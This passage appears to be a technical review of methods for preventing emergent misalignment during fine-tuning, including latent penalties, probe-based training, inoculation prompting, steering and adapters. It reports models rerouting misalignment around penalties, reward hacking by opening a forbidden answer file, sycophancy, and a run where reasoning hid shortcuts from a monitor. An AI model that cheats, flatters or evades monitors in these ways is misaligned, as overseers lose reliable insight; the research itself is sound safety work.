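Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with KL regularisation across six domains and a range of strengths. For a similar reduction in misalignment, KL regularisation usually preserved less of the in-domain behaviour. Their penalty also did better than preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which supply the unwanted trait during training. But they did not compare it with the method that Kaczér's team found best overall, mixing a small number of ordinary questions and answers into the training data. The team chose examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. Adding 5% of such data kept general misalignment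 between 0.3% and 1.5% and preserved the in-domain behaviour. Developers would most want to see this comparison because mixing in data needs no sparse autoencoder.

Penalizing internal activations does not always reduce misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues penalized movement of the activations in any direction at every fifth layer, and this had almost no effect on misalignment. However, they only tried penalty strengths up to 1, so a stronger penalty might work better.

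Another targeted penalty has outperformed KL regularisation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied models that become malicious after training on harmless-looking number sequences written by a malicious model. They estimated how far a model had drifted towards malice from the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. Their penalty is zero while this estimate stays within a narrow band around its starting value, and grows with the square of the distance outside that band. It cut malicious responses in a Qwen model from 29.55% to 6.45% without reducing accuracy on the number task. Matching this reduction with KL regularisation lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

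### Misalignment returns with more training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one epoch, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. In one run with a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs, not far below the 40% they saw after one epoch without a penalty.

The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the model still met the constraint on the 20 latents. But the bad behaviour had rerouted, meaning that it no longer depended on changes in those latents.

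The researchers considered three explanations, which could all be true at once:

1. The feature basis drifted. The sparse autoencoder learned its latents before the fine-tuning began. If fine-tuning changed how the model represents things, the same 20 latents might no longer stand for the same features, and the penalty would be holding down the wrong things.
2. The set of latents was incomplete. Other features at layer 20 could also produce misalignment, and the earlier layers learned to use them.
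3. Later layers bypassed the penalty. Layers 21 to 32 answer only to the ordinary loss, so they could have learned to produce misaligned answers from a layer 20 that looked harmless.

The evidence against drift is weak. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 accurately after extended training, and earlier research had found that such features usually persist through fine-tuning. But reconstruction can stay accurate even if some of the autoencoder's latents have changed their role in the model's behaviour.

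The case against a bypass is stronger. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long runs, misalignment still returned, so the behaviour can recur without retraining those layers. The layers may still contribute when they are trainable, and freezing them improved the results after one epoch.

The researchers then used activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another as the second model runs, to find out which activations contribute to a behaviour. They copied activations from the original model into the model in which misalignment had returned.

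One experiment replaced only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time, and then let the model write its answer. Replacing them before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later. The experiment did not replace the answer's activations, so it was only weak evidence about where the behaviour arises.

In the other experiment, they replaced the model's layer 20 activations, as it wrote each token, with those the original model would have had for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and the model refused only 2% of the time. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights but did not produce misaligned answers from the original model's activations, so whatever carried the misalignment was already present at layer 20.

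Patching shows where the signal passes, but not which features carry it. Replacing everything at layer 20 also removes any harmless changes that fine-tuning made there. To look for particular features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their three-stage search, comparing the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 more latents that could induce and repair misalignment, with an average score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set.

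Incomplete coverage would explain why the penalty stayed low while the behaviour came back, why freezing the later layers didn't help but restoring layer 20 did, and why a new search found more latents that affect misalignment. Fel and colleagues similarly found that concepts they had penalised moved to other directions.

### Adding the new latents

If the set was incomplete, enlarging it should help. Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined latents from the original search and the new one into a set of 100, then repeated the long training runs. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 latents at every penalty strength and throughout training, but it did not disappear.

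It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from blocking the new route. In the one-epoch experiments, larger sets of latents generally reduced misalignment more, and the size of the set mattered much more than where its latents came from. So a set of 100 latents from the original search alone might have done nearly as well, but the long runs did not include that comparison.

The result also does not show that the model eventually runs out of routes. The researchers did one round of finding and blocking new latents, and a model trained against 100 latents may find others. This kind of search could also miss some routes, because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately and the part it misses could carry a signal.

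Penalising larger sets of latents also tended to reduce the in-domain behaviour, and a strong penalty on a large set could make training unstable. A developer who penalises thousands of latents at high strength therefore can't assume the model will keep learning its task.

### Watching a penalised run

The penalty is the easiest thing to monitor, and a rise shows that the chosen features are moving, but a low value is weak evidence that the method is working. In the long BLOCK-EM runs, the penalty stayed near zero while misalignment returned. Liu and colleagues held their estimate of drift almost exactly at its starting value, yet about 6% of the model's responses were still malicious, compared with none before training. A penalty that stays flat while behaviour worsens is the clearest sign of rerouting.

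Developers therefore need to test behaviour directly, on subjects unrelated to the training data, and often enough to catch a sudden change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code without a penalty and saved each one every five steps. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared after step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. Testing only at the end of an epoch would have missed this onset.

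The number of test questions also affects how reliable these comparisons are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model repeatedly on the same risky financial advice, changing only the learning-rate schedule. With 24 test questions, some runs scored 16 or 17 points higher on a 100-point alignment scale than runs that had learned the training data less well. With more than 200 questions, the largest such gaps shrank to between 2 and 5 points, so most of the apparent differences were probably noise. The 29 prompts in the BLOCK-EM evaluation are enough to detect a fall from 40% to 3%, but a difference of a few points between two penalised models is weak evidence that one is better.

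The form of the questions can also change the result. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts substantially shifted the measured rate of misalignment. A developer should keep one set of questions fixed throughout a run, so that checkpoints are comparable, and use a second set with different lengths and formats. Some questions should resemble the training data, in case familiar cues trigger the misaligned behaviour.

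Misalignment scores for penalised and unpenalised models should be compared at the same training loss, excluding the penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell, so a penalised model might look safer only because it has learned less. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that stronger penalties raised the final loss only modestly, which suggests that slower learning does not explain most of their result. Developers should also track incoherent answers and refusals, since a rise in either can lower the misalignment score without changing the model's disposition.

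A developer can look for new routes by periodically repeating the comparison with the original model and steering along any unpenalised latents that have shifted a lot. If steering along more of these latents starts to induce misalignment, misalignment is probably developing through features the penalty doesn't cover, and this check may reveal it before the behavioural tests do. Another possible signal, from Schreiber and Goldstein, is how closely the changes in the model's weights line up with a direction already linked to misalignment. This signal does not depend on which latents were chosen, but researchers have tried it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

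When these signs appear, the simplest response is to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment develop, the last checkpoint before it appeared had at least 90% of the coding skill. In the other two, that checkpoint had 75% and 87%. If the checkpoint has too little of the skill, the developer can add the new latents to the penalty and restart from the original model, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. Their experiments do not show whether adding latents partway through a run would remove a route to misalignment that has already formed.

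## How a penalised concept changes its encoding

In the long BLOCK-EM runs, misalignment came back while the penalty stayed near zero. This can happen because a penalty acts on only one way of reading a concept from a layer, such as a latent or a direction, and the layer can encode the same information in many other ways.

### Two encodings that a probe can miss

Suppose a task needs a signal s, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A layer has two coordinates, h₁ = as and h₂ = bs, and the output is their sum, which should equal s. The model starts with a = 1 and b = 0, so the first coordinate carries the whole signal. A developer who wants s gone adds the penalty h₁². Since s² = 1, the total loss is:

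L = (1 − a − b)² + a²

At first the output is perfect, so the only gradient comes from the penalty, and it is 2 for a and 0 for b. With a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers a from 1 to 0.8. The output now falls short by 0.2, so the task loss pushes both weights up. In the next step b rises to 0.04, but a still drops to 0.68 because the penalty's gradient on a is larger than the task's. Training ends at a = 0 and b = 1, where the penalty is zero and the output is perfect again. A probe on the first coordinate then finds nothing, but a new probe fitted to both coordinates finds s in the second.

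The penalty caused an error, and that error made b grow. If the layer had also carried another signal that gave the right answer, training could have used that signal instead to remove the error.

A developer could respond by penalising every direction along which s can be read. But some encodings have no such direction. Let r be a random sign, independent of s, and let the coordinates be h₁ = r and h₂ = rs:

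| s | r | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe computes αh₁ + βh₂ + c. Its average score is c whether s is 1 or −1, so the score has no correlation with s. Yet the product of the two coordinates is r²s, which equals s. The next layer can recover s without multiplication, because |h₁ + h₂| − 1 also equals s, and two ordinary hidden units can compute an absolute value.

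### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that builds tools for reading what happens inside models, use the term Mechanistic Shaping for training a model under rules about its internal concepts. A rule about expression limits how much of a concept appears in the model's activations or output, while a rule about reliance limits how much the output depends on the concept. A model can rely on a concept without expressing it in its output. For example, a model has to rely on recognising harm to refuse a request for help with a poisoning, but its answer should not express any harm.

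To penalise expression, a developer adds a term based on a probe's score to the loss. To penalise reliance, the developer measures how much the output changes when the activations move along the concept's direction, and adds the square of that measure to the loss. In the bird network, where y = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ and a₂ carries the background, the simplest measure is the gradient of y with respect to a₂, which is v₂. Penalising v₂² trains the network not to use the background.

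Another measure, gradient × input, multiplies this gradient by the activation, giving v₂a₂. Shrinking a₂ while enlarging v₂ does not evade this penalty, because the product stays the same. The network can still bring the product to zero, either by no longer reading the background (v₂ = 0) or by no longer encoding it (a₂ = 0). In the second case, nobody can monitor the concept in that layer any more.

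After training a model against a probe, a developer needs to know how far to trust the probe. Fel et al. distinguish five levels of monitoring, according to how much of the original monitor may change.

| Level | Monitor | What it finds in the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | Misses s in both |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | Finds s after it moves to h₂, but misses it in r and rs |
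| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | Finds s in both |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Finds s once a later layer has decoded it |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Can judge behaviour, but not what this model encodes |

### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds, a standard test of shortcut learning, with 2,066 training photographs in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. For testing, they placed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds and reported accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. They estimated the background direction from 64 other birds by averaging the difference in activations between each bird on water and the same bird on land.

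A pretrained image model fine-tuned without a penalty classified 51.6% of the worst group correctly. With reliance penalties at the last layer, it classified between 93% and 97.7% correctly. Some penalties, including the plain gradient penalty, left the original background probe almost perfectly accurate, while the penalties that produced the most accurate models reduced its accuracy to near chance.

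When the researchers kept penalising the direction they had measured at the start, the model began encoding the background along a new direction that the original probe missed, as in the two-coordinate example. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept the penalty on the current encoding, and accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

With regular recomputing, the gradient × input penalty erased background information from the last layer. The average activations for land and water merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could not detect the background. Under the plain gradient penalty, the averages stayed apart, which is consistent with the difference between the two formulas.

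The nonlinear form appeared when the team applied an older erasure method, LEACE, to a middle layer. LEACE makes the average activations of the two groups equal, which is enough to stop linear probes from telling them apart. The team scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original probe scored 0.44, a new linear probe 0.59, and a nonlinear probe more than 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. The reliance penalties did not produce a nonlinear form in the layer where LEACE did. The original probe still scored at least 0.98 under all of them, with worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8%. So on real images, the evidence that a concept can survive in nonlinear form comes from erasing it rather than penalising it.

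When the image model was frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Penalising the difference in averages gave about 90% accuracy on the worst group, compared with about 80% for penalising a trained probe's direction. A probe's direction is the one that best detects the background, which can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the background changes.

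Capturing a concept can also take several directions. Chest X-rays of a collapsed lung often show a drain, because a drain is the treatment. One classifier was trained on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Its accuracy on the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalising one direction, taken from labelled drains, closed most of the gap. A language model then picked out suspicious sparse autoencoder latents without seeing any drain labels, and penalties on directions derived from those latents matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. Sets of eight directions worked better than one. The comparison with balanced training is rough, because each test group had only 25 patients and a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

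### What sets the speed of re-encoding

Fel and colleagues mathematically analysed a small linear network after removing a concept from it by blocking one direction. Just after the removal, a new encoding of the concept grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the network's errors and the concept, so it does not grow if the two are uncorrelated. In the two-coordinate example, b likewise grew only once the output had begun to fall short.

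The new encoding forms along directions that later layers already read, and these directions also carry the wanted features. Removing the new direction therefore removes some of those features too, even if a developer finds it quickly.

The team then tried repeated removal in a small network that could reach 80.6% accuracy with the unwanted feature and at most 65.2% without it. When they recomputed the blocked direction every 20 steps or less often, the feature came back in linear form each time. Recomputing the direction and removing it once more cut accuracy to about 50%, below the 65.2% possible without the feature. When they recomputed it every 10 steps or more often, linear probes found almost no trace of the feature, but a nonlinear probe read it almost perfectly, and accuracy stayed at 80% after another removal. The network had learned to multiply the feature by a wanted one, much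 like r and rs.

This finding is awkward because frequent recomputing helped on Waterbirds. Updating the penalty too slowly gives the encoding time to drift, but updating it very often may push the concept into a form that the usual probes cannot read. The experiment used one random seed and a network in which the task always favoured the unwanted feature. It does not establish a safe update interval for larger models, but it is a reason to fit a nonlinear probe whenever the penalty keeps changing direction.

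### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users when it shouldn't. Fel and colleagues measured one form of this in OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it factual multiple-choice questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and counted how often it changed them.

Sycophancy rises sharply during OLMo 3's direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training stage that teaches the model to prefer one answer in each pair to the other. Most of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a small Qwen model. Earlier research had found the large model more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. But a language-model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with a probe reduced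 sycophancy only slightly.

They then penalised how much the model's preference between the two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. When they measured this dependence with gradient × input, sycophancy stayed close to its level before the DPO stage, and the model kept nearly all the improvement on other benchmarks. The same penalty worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Two other reliance penalties that had worked on images did not help. Inoculation prompting and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward for individual answers did no better than training more slowly.

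The result is good evidence that a penalty can affect a disposition that comes from the data as a whole and that no filter can detect in individual examples. The original probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe separated the examples perfectly.

### Whether gradients flow through the score

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A developer can subtract a probe's score from the reward, treating the score as a fixed number. Training then favours attempts with low probe scores. The developer can also let the gradient pass through the probe and into the activations it takes as input. Training then also adjusts the weights so that the same attempt would get a lower probe score, which can happen without any change in the model's behaviour. The penalty in the two-coordinate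 example used this second method.

Fel and colleagues compared these options on a number puzzle, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but the prompt gave only a range that contained the target. A separate file held the exact target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty on a random direction made no difference. Every penalty on a reward-hacking direction almost eliminated file opening, and the models then solved 96–98% of puzzles without it. Discarding the attempts that opened the file succeeded in only one of three runs.

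The solving rate overstates how well these models had learned arithmetic puzzles. The penalty blocked one shortcut, but the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could still earn the full reward by learning that pattern.

A test on chess puzzles is more convincing. The models had not trained on chess, and a forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on the number puzzles, it opened the file in 99% of attempts and solved 1% of the puzzles honestly. The penalised models opened the file in at most 0.4% of attempts and solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly.

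In another experiment, the researchers trained two chat models to stop giving harmful answers. The table shows the probe results from these experiments alongside those for sycophancy. The reward-hacking figures are balanced accuracy, and the others are AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

| Experiment | Original probe, before training | Original probe, after training | New linear probe, after training |
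|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, reliance penalty | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reward hacking, score used only as a reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Reward hacking, gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

A new linear probe worked in all four rows, including every reward-hacking checkpoint the researchers examined. They fitted and tested the reward-hacking probes on attempts that the original model had written and the trained models then processed. So the trained models still represented forbidden file access when it appeared in their input. The trained models cheated too rarely to show whether a new probe would catch some other form of cheating in their own attempts.

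The harmfulness experiment also shows the limits of protecting the probe. In the safest arrangement, the score came from a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. This reduced a Mistral model's harmfulness rating from 0.70 to 0.01, and the original probe kept working. Passing the gradient through the probe reduced the rating to 0.16. But the models trained against the frozen copy refused 14–20% of harmless requests, compared with 2–10% for those trained through the probe. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless.

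After 400 updates of training through the probe, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. The activations had also grown so large that some tokens crossed a cut-off beyond which the penalty no longer applied. These harmfulness results come from one seed, but the reward-hacking results, averaged over three seeds, go in the same direction.

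### A penalty that reached written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. According to the report's figures, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

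If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone judging by the written reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this is a single comparison between small runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

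The incident is only an analogy for penalties on activations. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Moving a concept to another direction in the activations is harder, because later layers must still be able to use it. A developer can also fit a new probe to activations that have changed, but has no equivalent way to recover a sentence the model never wrote. In both cases, though, penalising a sign of bad behaviour can reduce the sign while the behaviour increases.

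### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Many people in AI safety think that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two versions of this objection. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers rely on the detector to learn that a model is misbehaving.

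The objection assumes that training rewards evading the detector, that evasion builds up fast enough to matter, and that the developer has no replacement for the detector. Defenders mostly accept the first assumption. A bad attempt that the detector misses receives the same score as a good one, however training uses the score. Other research has found that models can learn to evade a monitor while keeping the behaviour it was meant to catch.

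Sources disagree about how fast evasion builds up. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 32 attempts, of which an accurate probe flags 16 as reward hacking. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so rewarding them mostly teaches honesty. If the gradient passes through the probe, though, rotating one direction slightly is much easier than changing a behaviour spread across the whole model. The reward-hacking results support this reasoning, since the original probe's score fell to 0.57 when the gradient passed through it and only to 0.87–0.90 when it did not.

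But the argument describes only the start of training. Suppose one of the 16 unflagged attempts is a hack that the probe missed, and it earns twice the task reward of an honest attempt. Training then reinforces it more than any honest attempt, and it becomes more common in the next batch. Byrnes later added a similar caveat to his own argument: if a model happens to deceive without setting off an alarm, training will reinforce that deception. The number puzzle put little of this pressure on the probe, because the model could earn the full reward without touching the file. A task that can't be solved honestly would be a much harder test.

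Byrnes thinks that straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools is almost definitely a very bad idea. He defends such training only for a system that stores its beliefs apart from its desires, as he thinks the human brain does. Training could then use a detector's reading of the beliefs to change the desires, without any gradient directly altering the beliefs to fool the detector. Current language models have no such division. Scoring with a frozen copy is similar in that training cannot change the detector, but the model can still learn to write text that the copy misjudges, as the moralising answers show.

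A developer will have another detector to fall back on only if they have planned for one. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that the main problem is training on every reliable method a developer has. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* similarly suggests using one set of techniques for training and a different set for testing. Fel's experiments offer some support, since new probes worked after the original ones had failed. But a new probe needs labelled examples, which are easy to produce for attempts to open a forbidden file and much harder to produce for a form of deception that nobody has noticed. A reserved test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is selecting for models that pass, even if the test score never enters the loss.

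*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* accepts training on these tools only if no capabilities training happens at the same time or afterwards, because the model might otherwise relearn the bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. It also recommends evaluating the version of the model from before training on the tools. This rule would limit the damage but also exclude prevention, which has to act while the model is learning the task.

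Goodfire has a different objection to some of these methods. It argues that a method will eventually fail if it opposes what the model learns from the data. In its example, a developer trains a model on maths solutions written in pirate slang and tries to keep the slang out by removing the pirate direction from every gradient. Predicting the text still requires the slang, so the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire prefers to work out what the model would learn from each example and then choose which of those things it learns. It also reports that a probe on a frozen copy of the model reduced hallucinations, kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this, because it offers a training platform based on such methods.

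*Goodfire and training on interpretability* questions whether choosing among parts of a gradient really differs from penalising a thought, and raises the concern that pressure on any technique eventually degrades it. The choice does depend on the developer's labels for those parts, which can be wrong or incomplete. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* takes a position between the two camps. It leaves open whether frontier developers would benefit overall from these methods, and describes them as painful to use at that scale, but argues that it would be a mistake not to do the research to find out.

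Goodfire's principle explains much of the evidence. On Waterbirds, the shape of the bird predicts the right answer as well as the background does, so a model can give up the background without losing accuracy. The small network that hid a feature in a product could not do the task as well without that feature, so training kept pushing it to rebuild the feature. Having an alternative doesn't guarantee safety, because the model's encoding of the background on Waterbirds still drifted when the penalised direction stayed fixed. But developers can use the principle to check a penalised model by measuring whether its errors on the task still correlate with the unwanted concept. If they do, training is still pushing the model to bring the concept back.

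When a concept helps the model with its task, a stronger penalty on the same direction increases the error that drives the concept elsewhere. The developer can instead change the data or the task so that the concept no longer helps. A monitor can also guide training without altering the reward, by choosing which parameters each example updates, as in gradient routing.

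## Supplying the unwanted trait during training so that it is not learned

A developer can produce the unwanted trait during training with something temporary, such as an instruction in the prompt, and remove that temporary source before release. This removes the error that the model would otherwise reduce by learning the trait, so there is less pressure on the weights to encode it. Penalizing the model for representing the trait leaves that error in place, because the training data still reward the trait, and the error pushes the model towards another encoding.

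Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0 and sets how strongly the model flatters users, and the training answers flatter at a strength of 1. With a loss of (1 − w)², the first gradient is −2, and training raises w to 1. Now suppose the developer adds a fixed 0.9 to the strength of the flattery during training, from outside the weights. The loss becomes (1 − w − 0.9)², the first gradient is −0.2, and training stops at w = 0.1. Once the developer removes the 0.9, the model flatters at a strength of only 0.1.

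The offset has to be the right size and supply only the unwanted trait. An offset of 1.2 would push w down to −0.2, leaving the model less flattering than before training. If the offset also supplied half of a wanted trait, such as friendliness, the model would learn only the other half.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The offset is a direction that the developer adds to the activations throughout fine-tuning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, reran the method as follows:

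1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. The language model also writes 50 questions that tend to bring the trait out.
2. The original model answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge model scores the answers, and the developer keeps the pairs in which both answers are coherent and only the intended one shows the trait.
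3. The developer averages one layer's activations over each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v.
4. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces that layer's activations h with h + αv at every token. A strength of α = 5 worked better than α = 1.
5. The developer removes v before deployment.

Riché's team tested this on nine datasets that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the four existing methods tested.

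Three of the datasets taught traits that the original model would not or could not show on request. Steering still worked on two of them. But step 2 had rejected every pair of answers for these traits, so the researchers kept the pairs with the largest score differences instead.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, leaves the answers unchanged, fine-tunes as usual, and then omits the instruction at deployment. Two teams published the method in October 2025, in separate papers with the same main title.

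In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. They also found that training on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed.

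In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved problems properly more often after training than before. It had presumably learned from these programs how to use Python syntax and follow instructions.

Inoculation reduces some traits much more than others. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) measured traits on a 100-point scale after training on data in which every answer showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. Inoculation cut the use of capitals in French answers from 90.5 to 9.1, but harmful financial advice only from 94.5 to 84.2. Emergent misalignment in the financial model still fell from 81.0% to 28.4% of coherent answers.

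The financial prompt may have supplied too small an offset. Riché and colleagues found that the original model often did not give dangerous advice when instructed to, perhaps because it refused. If the model ignores a prompt, that prompt does not account for the trait in the training data. Wichers and colleagues therefore recommend testing candidate prompts on the original model and choosing the one that elicits the trait most strongly. In four cases, the correlation between how well a prompt elicited a trait and how well it inoculated against that trait ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

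This rule has exceptions. One prompt against sycophancy told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. None of the prompts that worked on the Qwen coding model had elicited any hacking from it before training. That model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the offset may have appeared only as training went on.

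The best evidence that the offset matters comes from a two-stage experiment by Tan's team. They first trained a Qwen model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after this training. Irrelevant prompts also failed to protect against emergent misalignment, as did a prompt that was very similar to a successful one but left out the unwanted behaviour.

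*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Putting the trait in a temporary adapter

A prompt can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Riché and colleagues therefore supply the trait with extra weights, in the form of a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Their procedure has three steps:

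1. Train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. These data can come from a different source than the main task.
2. Freeze this adapter and leave it attached while a second adapter learns from the task data.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the second one.

In the experiment that best shows the difference from prompting, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 French answers encoded with a cipher. They wanted the model to learn French without learning to write in the cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". The training data contained no unencoded French words.

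Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach the model the cipher, though the decoded French scored only a little above 0.20 out of 1. Describing the cipher in an inoculation prompt did not prevent this. With the inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French but did not reliably learn the cipher. This is one of the few results in which temporarily supplying something kept a model from learning a new capability, as opposed to a disposition.

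Two control experiments support the explanation. An adapter with random weights of the same size had no more effect than ordinary fine-tuning, and an adapter carrying an unrelated trait suppressed the target trait less than an adapter carrying the target trait itself. Matching the adapter's training data to the task did not clearly help, so a developer could reuse one adapter for many tasks.

The basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait than it did with prompting or steering. Riché and colleagues built two variants with trainable gates that reduce the adapter's effect on some inputs. These variants preserved more of the wanted trait but were less effective at suppressing the unwanted one. Across the nine datasets, the three versions together gave better trade-offs than the older methods, but the confidence intervals are too wide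 to show how much better.

### Removing the concept's directions instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes the activations only during training, but it removes the concept instead of adding it.

The developer compares activations before and after fine-tuning and extracts the main directions of change. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate each direction most strongly and picks the directions that represent the unwanted concept. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again while removing those directions at each step:

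h ← h − QQᵀh

Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concept. The method removes these directions from the model's activations. For example, if Q holds the single direction (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) become (0, 4). The removal applies to both the forward pass and the gradients, so the model has to learn its task without these directions.

Ablating a direction during training does not fit the idea of supplying the trait well. Suppose the strength of flattery is a + b, where a acts through the ablated direction and b through another, and both start at 0. With the first route blocked, the loss is (1 − b)². The initial gradient on a is 0, but on b it is −2, the same as without ablation, so training raises b to 1. An offset of 0.9 would have reduced both initial gradients to −0.2. Ablation therefore leaves the error in place and, like a penalty,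 risks the model learning flattery through another route.

Blocking a shortcut makes more sense than supplying it when the data allow another solution. A network that classifies birds by their background learns to use the feet if the developer blocks the background, but not if the developer supplies it. Supplying a shortcut does less harm if the shortcut gives only part of the answer. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance meant a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4. Adding an instruction to rate such reviews higher prevented most of the accuracy loss that the shortcut would have caused, perhaps because the model still had to use the rest of the review to choose between 3 and 4.

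In the comparison by Riché's team, ablation gave worse average trade-offs than the inoculation adapters, though it did slightly better than prompting on traits that were hard to elicit. The team's modified version of ablation removed the five leading directions of change at each of three layers if a judge model rated them relevant enough. The team took these directions from the inoculation adapter's activations because that adapter contained the unwanted trait without the wanted one.

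### The "explaining away" account

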